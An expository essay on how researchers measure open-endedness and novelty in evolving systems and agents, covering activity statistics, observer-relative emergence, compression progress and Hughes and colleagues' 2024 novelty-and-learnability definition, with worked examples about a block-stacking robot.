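Building a shadow is often difficult, because the researcher has to find every event in which selection acts and replace it with a random choice. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), proposed a simpler filter. They label every organism alive at some moment, let offspring inherit the labels, and wait t generations. The filter then keeps only the components whose lineages still survive.

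If the components are genomes, the researchers first strip out the positions that do nothing. They disable each position in turn and keep it only if the organism's fitness falls. They then compute four measures:

- Change is the number of components that pass the filter now but didn't at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number that pass now and have never passed before.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative positions in any component that passes.
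- Ecology is −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the share of the filtered population that belongs to component c.

Suppose components A and B pass at the first check, B and C at the second, and A and C at the third. At the second check, C adds 1 to both change and novelty. At the third, A adds 1 to change because it didn't pass at the second, but nothing to novelty because it had already passed at the first. Ecology is 1 if the two components have equal shares of the population, but only about 0.47 if one has 90%.

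Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on two systems whose behaviour they already understood. One was the NK landscape, a mathematical model in which each organism is a string of bits and each bit's value depends on some of its neighbours. With standard settings, the population climbed a peak and stopped, and novelty had reached zero by the end in all but one run. When they penalised organisms for resembling each other, change and ecology rose but final novelty did not, which suggests that the population was cycling through old solutions. A higher mutation rate kept novelty going but reduced complexity. Dolson and colleagues attribute the extra novelty to chance preserving new lineages for longer than t. Some lineages therefore pass this filter by luck, and a shadow would have removed them.

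The other system was Avida, a population of computer programs that copy themselves and compete for space. When programs earned extra computing time by performing logical operations, complexity kept rising throughout the experiment. Without those rewards, complexity rose, fell and levelled off as the programs became more efficient copiers. Novelty in Avida declined slowly. Complexity can therefore rise while novelty falls, which a single verdict of "open-ended" or "not open-ended" would hide. Dolson and colleagues prefer to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree.

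### Attempts to fool the measures

A good test should reject systems that nobody would call open-ended. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models to meet the 1998 criteria and reported that they eventually did. He called their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than unbounded activity. Channon rejects the two counterexamples because one showed less new activity than its shadow, the other showed lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had examined both only during their initial growth.

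In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Stout and Spector (2005) tried to break the test by getting systems that seemed intuitively unlifelike into class 3, but none of the systems got there. Channon quotes their conclusion that simple fitness functions seem to force a trade-off between innovation and persistence. If the target keeps moving, new components keep arriving but old ones become useless and vanish, while a fixed target lets old components last but new ones stop arriving. To pass, a system has to keep requiring innovations while its earlier ones remain useful.

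This supports the test, because requiring both new activity and growing total activity rules out many easy tricks. But failing to find a counterexample among simple systems doesn't show that none exists, and Dolson and colleagues later wrote that it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without matching what people mean by open-ended. They point out that a component's counter rises in the same way whether the component is part of continuing improvement or just stays useful in its current form. If 51% of the components persist forever, even the median count grows without limit, whatever happens to the rest.

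The most instructive case relies on complexity and diversity instead of activity. In 2019 Arend Hintze published a simple system that, he claimed, met all the requirements for open-ended evolution proposed in several earlier papers. As Taylor (2020) describes it in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a genome of left, right and forward instructions. It earns points for each square it crosses, and more if few other agents crossed that square. Hintze measured complexity by the size of a genome after a standard program compressed it, and diversity by the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another. Both grew exponentially. Yet the agents only walked ever longer and more irregular paths, and Hintze found their behaviour underwhelming.

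Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity, and that open-endedness might then follow without further work. Taylor agrees that better definitions would help but thinks Hintze has misdiagnosed the problem. He also disputes that the system meets the requirements Taylor himself had proposed earlier. In Taylor's view, the system can explore its space of paths but can never discover anything that opens up a new space, because each gene has one fixed meaning and the world has no physics through which a sequence of moves could have further effects. He contrasts it with simulations in which agents evolve bodies or use tools in a physical environment, where the same genes can have consequences that nobody wrote into them.

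Taylor's diagnosis seems right, and it also explains why a better complexity measure wouldn't be enough. A long random string of turns is hard to compress, so Hintze's measure gives irregular paths high scores even when the irregularity is useless. A better measure might ignore useless irregularity, but it would still score only paths. The blocks robot is similarly limited as long as it has no way to represent tilt.

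### What the researcher has to choose

What counts as lasting depends on which component is tracked, and Bedau and Packard described two ways this choice can go wrong. Counters on single genes can miss useful innovations that are new combinations of old genes, because the genes themselves are no more common than before. Counters on individual letters of DNA can make rapid change in stretches with no function look like evolution. De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a component, and they acknowledged that ToLSim might pass if they tracked individuals or species instead.

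A researcher also has to choose which components to count before applying the statistics, so no counter exists for a kind of component that appears later. Bedau and colleagues call this the emergence problem. They expect major innovations to show up indirectly in the existing counters. For example, the origin of multicellular life would affect counters for cell types. This is plausible for an innovation with such wide effects, but a smaller one could easily go undetected.

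Another choice is how long a change must last to count. In a population of N asexual organisms without selection, it typically takes about 2N generations until everyone descends from a single earlier individual. A filter of that length still lets through some lineages that survived by chance, and a shorter one lets through more. Dolson and colleagues mostly set the filter length t equal to the population size, a compromise that removed much of the noise, and found that longer filters lowered the measured amount of change. *Genesis* (2026), a recent platform for studying evolution without fitness functions, uses a fixed horizon of 500 generations. A run counts as "sustained" if the median share of genetic edits that outlast the horizon is at least 0.1. The stricter criterion for open-ended growth is that the organisms' complexity keeps rising, and no experiment on the platform has met it.

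Not every measure rewards lasting. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which studies a version of the Lenia worlds in which patterns can't gain or lose mass overall, uses one that gives no credit for periods of stasis. As *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) defines it, a component scores (p(t) − p(t−1))² whenever its share p of the population rises, and nothing otherwise. A component therefore can't add to its score while its share stays the same, but the total depends on how often the researcher samples. If a share rises from 0.1 to 0.5 between two samples, the score is 0.4² = 0.16. If the researcher records the same rise in four equal steps of 0.1, the score is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04.

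Some of these choices matter less than others. Bedau and Packard picked their threshold by looking at a plot, but reported that a wide range of values gave similar patterns. Judging whether a curve is bounded takes more care. De Pinho and Sinapayen did this by eye and recommend a more systematic method, while Dolson and colleagues suggest fitting several models to the curve and checking whether the best one has a limit. All these choices make the result depend on the observer, but they don't make it a matter of taste.

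### An agent's goals as components

We could apply the same statistics to an agent that sets its own goals. The goals would be the components, and each goal's counter would go up each day the agent pursued it. Counting a goal just because it remains in the agent's memory would not work, because if an agent never deletes a goal, its neutral shadow never loses one either, and subtracting the shadow leaves almost nothing. Counting pursuit is also closer to what Bedau and Packard did with the bugs' genes. The shadow would be an agent that takes up and drops goals at the same times as the real one but picks them at random.

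The measure would separate goals that an agent keeps returning to from passing ones, without requiring anyone to specify a distance between goals. If the blocks robot tries "balance one on its edge" once by accident and never again, the goal stays below the threshold. If it returns to the goal for weeks, far more often than random choice would explain, we have evidence that the new goal matters to the agent's behavior.

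But persistence is a worse sign of value in goals than in genes. A useful gene tends to stay in use, whereas a learner often drops a goal because it has succeeded. Akakzia and colleagues' simulated arm, for example, tends to move on from a goal once it has mastered it. A goal the arm struggled with for a month would therefore have a higher count than an easy one that taught it something in an afternoon.

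The choice of component matters just as much here. The island agent drew a different figure in each of twenty-five sessions, so the component "draw a figure" would reach a count of 25, while a separate component for each shape would reach only 1.

A goal's role can also change while its name stays the same. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) criticises activity statistics for ignoring components that acquire new functions or become obsolete. For example, a robot might stack four blocks once a day, at first for practice and later to reach a shelf. The counter for "stack four" would go up by one each day in both periods, so it would not show the change.

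Finally, a goal can last even if it differs little from earlier ones. Suppose the robot adopts "stack five", "stack six" and "stack seven" in turn and keeps practising all of them. Their counters would climb as steadily as the counter for "balance one on its edge", even though anyone who had watched the robot build its first few towers could have predicted these goals.

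## Novelty as the failure of an observer's model

An observer who could predict "stack five" from the blocks robot's earlier towers would probably not predict "balance one on its edge". One approach to novelty counts something as new to an observer when the observer's model of the system can no longer predict the system's behavior. A model can be anything that turns observations into predictions, from a rule of thumb to a trained neural network.

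The approach goes back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, and Cariani (1997) developed it further in *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*. It is usually called "emergence relative to a model", where emergence means the appearance of something new in a system. *Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) divides the process into three periods. First the observer's model predicts the system's behaviour correctly, then the behaviour departs from the predictions, and finally the observer finds a new model that works.

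As Soler-Adillon explains, the theory requires the observer to commit to the first model, by defining the system's states and the transitions between them, before looking for anything new. Otherwise the observer could wait to see what the robot does and then choose a model that doesn't fit the behaviour.

### New combinations and new variables

Cariani's main distinction is between two kinds of emergence, which differ in what the observer must do to predict the system again. In combinatoric emergence, existing elements form new combinations, like writing a new string of letters. In creative emergence, a new kind of element appears, like adding a letter to the alphabet. Cariani separates the two by counting the variables in the observer's model. The model needs no new variables if the system only recombines existing elements, but each new independent variable raises its dimension by one.

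An observer might describe the robot's table with the nine yes-or-no facts about three blocks and have a model that predicts the robot will only ever build single towers. If the robot then lays a block across two others, the prediction fails, but the nine facts can still describe the bridge, because the top block is above both of the others. The observer needs a new rule but no new variable, so the novelty is combinatoric.

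Now the robot learns to balance a block on its edge. It pushes a lone block that lies flat, but keeps its arm still when the block is on its edge. The observer's nine variables have the same values in both situations. If the two situations occur equally often, no rule based on those variables can predict the robot's action in them correctly more than half the time. When the observer adds tilt as a tenth variable, every prediction is correct again, so the new behavior is creative.

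The number of variables an observer needs depends on how much of the past the model may use. If the notes also show that the robot takes longer to place a block on its edge, an observer who remembers the last placement can predict the next move without recording tilt. The number also depends on what the observer can see. Someone who could read every variable in a simulated robot's program, and had the computing power to run it ahead of time, would never need a new one. Creative emergence therefore requires that something about the system was hidden from the observer.

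A model can also fail when the system has done nothing new. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was departing from its predicted path, and they corrected the prediction by adding another planet, Neptune. Mercury also departed slightly from its predicted path, and correcting that prediction required replacing Newton's equations with Einstein's. Neither planet had changed how it moved. Bonabeau and Dessalles call it emergence even when a better instrument reveals a structure that was already there, such as the fractal layout of a city seen from a satellite. That definition is too broad for deciding whether an agent's goals are new. We can tell whether the system changed or the model was already wrong by running the old model on old records. If the model predicted last month's log of a robot correctly but fails on this month's, and the camera is the same, the robot has changed.

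### An observer with limited memory

Crutchfield (1994), in *The Calculi of Emergence*, asked how an observer can discover anything new when every description has to use the observer's current language. His observer has limited data, memory and time. It builds the smallest model that predicts a series of measurements as well as possible, and it treats two pasts as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. For a robot that strictly alternates between stacking and pushing, only the last move matters, so two states are enough.

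Sometimes the model keeps growing as the observer tries to make it more accurate. For example, a robot might build a tower, remove all of it one block at a time, and then start another of any height. To predict whether the next move will add or remove a block, the observer has to keep track of the height. For towers of up to N blocks, a model with a fixed list of states needs 2N of them: one for the empty table, N for the heights on the way up, and N − 1 for the heights on the way down. An observer with room for 20 states can therefore model towers of at most ten blocks.

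Crutchfield proposes that the observer should move to a richer class of models when the current one is about to exhaust its memory, and he reserves the word "innovation" for this step. In the tower example, the richer class has a counter, so the single rule "keep removing blocks until the counter reaches zero" covers every height. After that, no taller tower can make the model fail, so "stack nineteen" would no longer count as new in this sense.

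His own main example is the logistic map, a one-line equation whose output is regular or chaotic depending on a single setting. He recorded each value only as a 0 or a 1 and built models from the resulting strings. At the setting where chaos begins, one model had 47 states, and the number kept growing as he considered longer strings. But the states were arranged in a regular way, and by looking for patterns among them rather than in the raw data, he found a finite model that repeatedly rewrites two strings of symbols.

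This is a more definite criterion than a wrong prediction, since a whole class of models fails when no finite member of it is enough. In practice, though, the observer has only seen the model grow so far and has to extrapolate that it would keep growing. Moving to a new class also takes some undirected discovery because, as Crutchfield acknowledges, nobody has a complete, ordered list of the elements a richer model might need. As with Mercury, the innovation happens in the observer, since the logistic map follows the same equation throughout and the tower-building robot never changes its habits.

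### Placing the observer inside the system

Crutchfield was dissatisfied with relying on an outside observer who already has a list of patterns to look for. He compares such an observer to someone who receives a coded message and uses a codebook to read it, treating any signal missing from the codebook as noise. Scientists once denied that there were patterns in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture now known for its spiral waves. They later changed their minds, though the chemicals behaved the same way as before.

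He therefore proposed a stronger notion, "intrinsic emergence", in which the system itself uses the new pattern. His example is an efficient market. Prices emerge from the traders' combined behaviour, and each trader relies on those prices to decide what to produce or buy. The traders are the observers, so a price pattern is new relative to their models rather than an economist's.

This moves the observer inside the system, but someone outside still has to decide which part of the system is the observer and work out what that part can predict. Crutchfield's use of "model" includes models that are only implicit in an agent's behavior, and he says the designer may have to "excavate" them. To find out whether the blocks robot has its own model of tilt, an engineer might tip a block over and see whether the robot responds differently. A second engineer with a different test could reach a different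 conclusion.

However, the outsider no longer sets the standard for novelty and only has to discover it, so the outsider can be wrong. If the robot reliably treats tipped blocks differently, an engineer who says it has no model of tilt is mistaken, whatever patterns the engineer was looking for.

When the model is inside the system, its failures can cause novelty as well as reveal it. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) takes up Rosen's idea that organisms act on predictions from an internal model of themselves. Such a model is never entirely correct, and the paper argues that its errors occasionally produce something new. For instance, the blocks robot might misjudge its own grip and leave a block standing on its edge when it had meant to lay it flat.

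### Changes to a model and to its concepts

Cariani distinguishes new combinations from new variables, but some changes go deeper than adding a variable. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, therefore use three levels. They distinguish a model from its meta-model, the set of concepts available for writing models. A meta-model is to a model roughly what a map's key is to the map.

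- Variation is a change within the model. A variable takes a new value, as when a finch's beak grows or the price of an existing product rises.
- Innovation is a change to the model that the existing concepts allow, such as adding a new species to a model of an ecosystem.
- Emergence is a change to the meta-model. The observer needs a new concept, for example when single cells form the first multicellular organism and the model needs a new level of organisation.

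Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Variation doesn't count, because any changing system produces it. A car's speed and amount of fuel vary, but the car never acquires a new kind of part. They suggest combining these levels of novelty with activity statistics, so that a researcher could measure separately whether each kind continues.

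The level of an event depends on how the observer wrote the starting model. For "balance one on its edge", all three answers are possible:

| The observer's starting model | The concepts available | What has to change | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and tilt of every block | Any measurement of a block | The value of tilt | Variation |
| The nine facts about pairs of blocks | Any yes-or-no fact about blocks | The list of facts | Innovation |
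| The nine facts about pairs of blocks | Only facts about pairs of blocks | The concepts, to allow facts about single blocks | Emergence |

The robot does the same thing in each row. The last two rows start from the same model and differ only in what the observer was prepared to add to it.

The same happens in Banzhaf and colleagues' own examples. If a species dies out, the observer can set its population to zero, which is variation, or delete it from the model, which is innovation. The first entity at a new level of organisation counts as emergence, but the second counts only as innovation because the meta-model already includes that level. A storm is just a large-scale pattern to someone modelling the atmosphere, but it can become an entity in its own right to a government. Once it meets the legal definition of a hurricane, it has a name and triggers the release of reconstruction money.

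This makes the levels easy to abuse. A researcher can start with very few concepts to report emergence, or very many to deny it. Fixing the model and meta-model before the experiment prevents the researcher from adjusting them to fit the results, but they may still be badly chosen. Banzhaf and colleagues require the model to represent reality well enough to be useful, which at least rules out a model that never described the robot's ordinary behaviour. Comparing two robots also requires using the same model and meta-model for both.

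Emergence can run out even when the concepts are well chosen, because each new level requires many more entities from the lowest one. If ten entities combine to make each entity at the next level, a single entity at level nine contains a billion entities from level zero. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended in theory from effectively open-ended systems, which produce enough open-ended events for the purpose at hand.

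### What the observer already knows

Two observers can record the same variables and still disagree. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) give three examples: more than 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a river in Chicago, a drone show in which the lights form a bird, and a flock of starlings. They report that most people call the starlings a swarm but not the ducks, and that people disagree about the drones. Engineers tend to look at the coordinated result and call the drones a swarm, whereas biologists and psychologists look at the process behind it and say they are not.

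Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence depends on the observer's background knowledge as well as on what the observer can perceive. Model failure also depends on both. Suppose an engineer programmed the blocks robot to start balancing blocks on their edges in its sixth week. A visitor's model would fail that week and the engineer's wouldn't, even though both had watched through the same camera. We therefore have to specify what an observer knows as well as which variables it records.

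Vega and Nowzari conclude from this that emergence is ultimately subjective. Their examples support only the weaker claim that emergence is relative to the observer, since it is a matter of fact whether the engineer's or the visitor's predictions failed.

### Noise and compression progress

Failed prediction cannot be enough for novelty, because no model can predict pure noise. If the robot chose each move by tossing a coin, the observer would keep getting about half the moves wrong, even though the robot would still be doing the same thing it did on the first day.

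Crutchfield's framework separates noise from structure with two measures. The entropy rate is the amount of information in each new observation that the observer could not have predicted. Statistical complexity is the amount of memory the observer needs in order to predict as well as possible:

C = −Σ pₛ log₂ pₛ

where pₛ is the share of the time that the system spends in state s. Here are both measures, in bits, for four robots that either stack or push at each step:

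| Behaviour | Entropy rate | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between stacking and pushing | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses at random, but never pushes twice in a row | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Chooses at random every time | 1 | 0 |

The third robot has two states. After stacking, which it does two-thirds of the time, it is equally likely to stack or push next, and after pushing it always stacks. The fourth is completely unpredictable but has only one state, because its past makes no difference to what it will do next.

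The coin-tossing robot rightly scores zero on statistical complexity. But statistical complexity measures how much structure there is, not whether any of it is new. The alternating robot would always score 1, even after everyone watching had learned the pattern.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a measure that rewards improvement in the model instead. It relies on a link between prediction and compression: an observer who can predict part of a record doesn't need to store that part. Compression progress is the number of bits an observer saves by improving its model:

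progress = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

In this formula, h is the whole history so far and C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to store it using model p. Both terms use the same history because a longer one would take more bits to store even if the model had improved. In the version used here, C also includes the bits needed to write down the model, so the observer gains nothing by copying the history into the model.

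For example, the robot has picked up 100 blocks, each either red or blue. In the observer's first model, every colour is a coin toss. This model takes 10 bits to write down, and the colours take another 100. A model in which red and blue alternate, starting with red, takes 30 bits to write down, and the colours then take no additional bits.

| The robot's choices | Bits with old model | Bits with new model | Progress |
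|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 110 | 110 (no better model found) | 0 |
| Alternating, and the observer has just noticed | 110 | 30 | 80 |
| Alternating, and the observer noticed long ago | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The observer gets a reward only when it discovers a pattern. It gets none for noise, which no model can compress, or for a familiar pattern, whose model is already as short as the observer can make it.

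Bonabeau and Dessalles similarly define emergence as a fall in the complexity of a system relative to the tools an observer has for describing it. Noticing another feature normally lengthens the description, but in emergence the new feature shortens it by making others redundant, as when a listener recognises a word and no longer has to remember its separate sounds. However, Bonabeau and Dessalles compare descriptions of the system at two different times, so complexity could also fall because the system itself had become simpler. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this problem by testing the old and new models on the same history.

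When applied to goals, compression progress undervalues the first appearance of something new. If a rule about edge-balancing takes 20 bits to write down and saves 5 bits each time the robot balances a block, the observer has saved as many bits as the rule takes by the fourth occasion and makes progress only from the fifth. Novelty search could give the first attempt a high score.

The measure also depends heavily on how well the observer learns. If a short program generates the robot's choices but makes them look random, an observer who can't work out the program sees only noise. But an observer who rereads an old log overnight can make a lot of progress while the robot is switched off. To credit that progress to a new goal, we would need to know which log entries the improved model encodes in fewer bits. If it saves as many bits on the robot's first week as on its latest, the observer has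 learned a habit the robot had from the start.

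## The 2024 definition: novel and learnable to an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) proposes that a system is open-ended, from an observer's perspective, if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer. This definition concerns whether the observer will still be surprised in the future, while compression progress measures only how much better the observer understands what has already happened.

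The definition has four parts:

- A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. They can be aircraft designs, research papers, trained agents or goals.
- An observer O examines them in order.
- After seeing the artifacts up to time t, the observer has a statistical model that can predict any later artifact. The model would normally be a learning algorithm, so it changes as t grows.
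- A loss ℓ(t, T) says how far the prediction made at time t was from the artifact that appeared at time T.

The system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

If the observer's model is frozen at any moment, then for every artifact produced after that moment, there is a later one that the frozen model predicts worse.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

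In words, pick any artifact. The more of the earlier artifacts the observer has seen, the better it predicts this one.

E stands for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. A researcher could estimate it by running identical copies of the system and averaging the losses. The earlier definition by Sigaud and colleagues did not specify what makes an artifact new to the observer. Researchers have since applied the 2024 conditions to other systems, including the training method in *ROTATE* (2025) for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

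### A table of losses

Suppose the blocks robot's first goal uses a single technique, such as stacking, and each later goal uses all the earlier techniques plus one that the observer has never seen, such as balancing a block on its edge. After seeing t goals, the observer knows t techniques and predicts that every later goal will use exactly those. If the loss on goal T is the number of techniques the observer failed to predict, then ℓ(t, T) = T − t.

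| Goals seen so far | Loss on goal 2 | Loss on goal 3 | Loss on goal 4 | Loss on goal 5 | Loss on goal 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |

Each row shows one frozen model's losses, which rise from left to right and would keep rising if the table continued, so the goals are novel. They would still be novel if a row dipped, as long as every entry had a larger one somewhere to its right. Each column shows the losses on one goal, which fall as the observer sees more of the earlier goals, so the goals are learnable. The loss on goal 5, for example, falls from 4 to 1.

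The first entry in every row is 1 because an observer who keeps up with the robot always misses exactly one technique in the next goal. The losses grow only for an observer who has stopped watching. The robot can therefore meet the definition even if its next goal never becomes harder to predict for an observer who keeps up.

The table is very different for a robot that builds each tower one block higher than the last. Once an observer has noticed the pattern, its loss is zero on every later goal. The losses in that row never rise, so the robot's goals fail the novelty condition, which must hold for every t. This definition can distinguish "stack five", "stack six" and "stack seven" from "balance one on its edge", which activity statistics could not.

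The learnability condition is strict. If seeing goal 3 gave the observer no help at all with goal 5, the condition would fail, however much the other goals helped. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history only has to be very likely to help:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

Here δ is a small probability that the researcher chooses.

### The loss as a measure of interest

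Neither condition explicitly includes interest, but Hughes and colleagues argue that the loss accounts for it, because the interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer chooses to learn about.

Their example is a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. The student ignores a paper's font but pays close attention to a new method, so the loss counts errors about methods but not about fonts. Someone who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and modern particle physics harder still, so the losses rise along a row. Reading the papers that a new paper cites makes its contents easier to predict, so the losses fall down a column.

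Choosing a loss is therefore much like choosing a behaviour descriptor for novelty search. If an observer's loss counts only errors in predicting tower height, the goal "balance one on its edge" does not affect that loss.

Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent a novel and learnable sequence of its own, and credit the system with it. Only the loss used to judge predictions has to stay the same, and the observer's model can keep changing, whereas emergence relative to a model required the observer to commit to the model itself.

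Hughes and colleagues list three practical ways to investigate whether a system is open-ended for a given observer: ask people how novel and learnable the artifacts are, ask a language model, or train a prediction algorithm on the artifacts as they arrive. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approach those of an ideal universal method.

### The version in terms of compression

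The same definition can use bits in place of losses. Let bits(t, T) be the length of the shortest description the observer can give of artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The conditions become:

- Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : bits(t, T′) > bits(t, T)
- Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : bits(t′, T) < bits(t, T)

Suppose the observer needs 10 bits to describe a technique it has never seen and 1 bit to refer to a familiar one. After one goal, it needs 1 + 4 × 10 = 41 bits to describe goal 5 and 51 bits to describe goal 6, so the row rises. After four goals, it needs 4 + 10 = 14 bits to describe goal 5, so the column falls.

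This version differs from Schmidhuber's compression progress by counting the bits needed for later artifacts. Rereading an old log therefore makes no difference unless it helps the observer with those artifacts.

Hughes and colleagues let the observer compress an artifact imperfectly, as long as the error stays below a chosen limit, so the student could leave out the font. The number of bits needed depends on that limit. To avoid picking one, they suggest plotting the bits needed against the error allowed. The whole curve should rise for later artifacts and fall as the history grows. They leave open whether this must hold at every level of error or only on average. They also conjecture that the compression version of the definition is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions.

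### Aircraft and televisions

Hughes and colleagues show why the observer matters by imagining a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse can't predict the designs, and seeing more of them doesn't help, so they are novel to the mouse but not learnable. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace can understand every design but finds none new. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both novel and learnable, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

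A television that shows random noise isn't open-ended for anyone. Take the simplest case, a screen with one pixel that is white (1) or black (0) with equal probability in each frame. The observer predicts the average of the frames so far, and the loss is the squared difference between this prediction and the actual frame. The expected loss is then 0.25 × (1 + 1/t):

| Frames seen so far | Expected loss on any later frame |
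|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.275 |
| 1,000 | 0.25025 |

The noise is learnable, because the observer's estimate improves with every frame, but it isn't novel, because a frozen model does equally badly on every later frame. Hughes and colleagues write that the television loses its novelty once the observer's model has converged. By their formula it was never novel, since this holds even for a model frozen after the first frame.

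Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to another random channel, each with its own kind of noise. A switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels contain no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't help the observer predict it, and the system isn't learnable. It may not be novel either, because novelty requires the expected loss to keep exceeding its earlier values, and a surprise at every switch doesn't guarantee that.

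### Time horizons

Both conditions are about an endless sequence, which nobody can observe in full. Hughes and colleagues therefore give the observer a time horizon τ and consider only values of t and T below it. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if it meets the conditions up to τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for every τ.

The finite version should be read slightly loosely, because the last artifact before the horizon has no later one that could be less predictable. It can sensibly be read as requiring the losses in each row to keep reaching new highs until shortly before τ.

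The horizon can depend on the observer's memory as well as on the system. Someone who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles might find them open-ended for a long time, because occasionally an article is more surprising than any before it, and knowledge of one subject helps with others. But a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, so a longer history no longer helps and learnability fails. If the reader sticks to a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty fails first, because the reader eventually understands every article.

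### AlphaGo and AdA

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, is the first real system that Hughes and colleagues call open-ended. The artifacts are its policies, the strategies it had at successive points in training. They argue that these policies are novel to expert players because AlphaGo wins with moves that professionals would consider unlikely, and learnable because people who study its play win more often against it. AlphaGo still went on to find policies that beat people who had learned from its earlier ones.

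This argument is plausible, but it uses two different losses, because the evidence for novelty is about which moves professionals expect and the evidence for learnability is about how often people win. To fill in a table, we would need the same loss for every entry. For example, professionals could study different numbers of AlphaGo's earlier policies and then predict the moves of a later one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An oracle that knew the optimal strategy for Go, and judged policies by how well they did against it, would never find a policy novel. An average player would find the policies novel earlier in training than an expert would, but would eventually be unable to learn from their unusual style. Policies can also be novel and learnable and still have large gaps in their skill. Researchers have found strategies simple enough for amateurs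 to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a closely related program.

Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer. AlphaGo trained by playing against its own policies, so it played against each new discovery and learned from it. An agent that sets its own goals could similarly judge whether each goal is surprising given its earlier ones.

AdA (Adaptive Agent) is a more informative example because it has a time horizon. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a DeepMind team trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combines a layout of objects, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, two objects that come close together might vanish and leave others in their place. The agent often has to discover these rules by experiment. The system allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, from which the researchers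 sampled a pool of 25 billion in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. An automatic curriculum then picked tasks at the edge of the agent's abilities, and these became more complex as the agent improved.

For AdA, the artifacts are copies of the agent saved at successive points in training, and the observer is a person who tries to predict what the next copy will be able to do. Hughes and colleagues argue that the person keeps seeing new abilities, and that the ordering of tasks by difficulty makes them learnable. They also say that novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so they call AdA finitely open-ended over that horizon.

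The one-month figure is a rough estimate. The AdA team measured the agent's scores on tasks it had not trained on, not how badly a person predicts its abilities. In the team's comparison of model sizes, improvement had slowed for every size, but training had not converged. The claim that the supply of tasks limits AdA has better support, because agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million.

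Every goal in XLand is a yes-or-no test written in a language that the designers fixed. Under this definition, a system can therefore be open-ended for a month without extending its goal space, as long as it keeps surprising the observer throughout.

Hughes and colleagues say something similar about POET, a program that evolves simulated terrains together with agents that learn to cross them. Random changes make the terrains novel, and each change is small enough that an observer can predict a terrain's features well from its ancestors. POET would stop being open-ended once its agents could cross every terrain that its designers' description allows.

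### Foundation models and later discoveries

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued that the foundation models of the time were not open-ended for any observer that can model their training data. A foundation model learns from a fixed dataset, and its success shows that the data have a learnable distribution. Once an observer has learned the same distribution, it can no longer improve its predictions, and any remaining surprise is due to randomness, as with the noisy television.

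This argument applies to a model that only reproduces patterns in a fixed dataset. Hughes and colleagues noted that developers keep retraining models on new data, and that a model might recombine ideas indefinitely if something outside it could check the results. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their definition but places many newer systems, such as language models with memory, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

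They also wrote that foundation models had a limited ability to discover new knowledge, but that statement is now out of date. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, and the company later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In early October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Later that month, it announced three more discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November.

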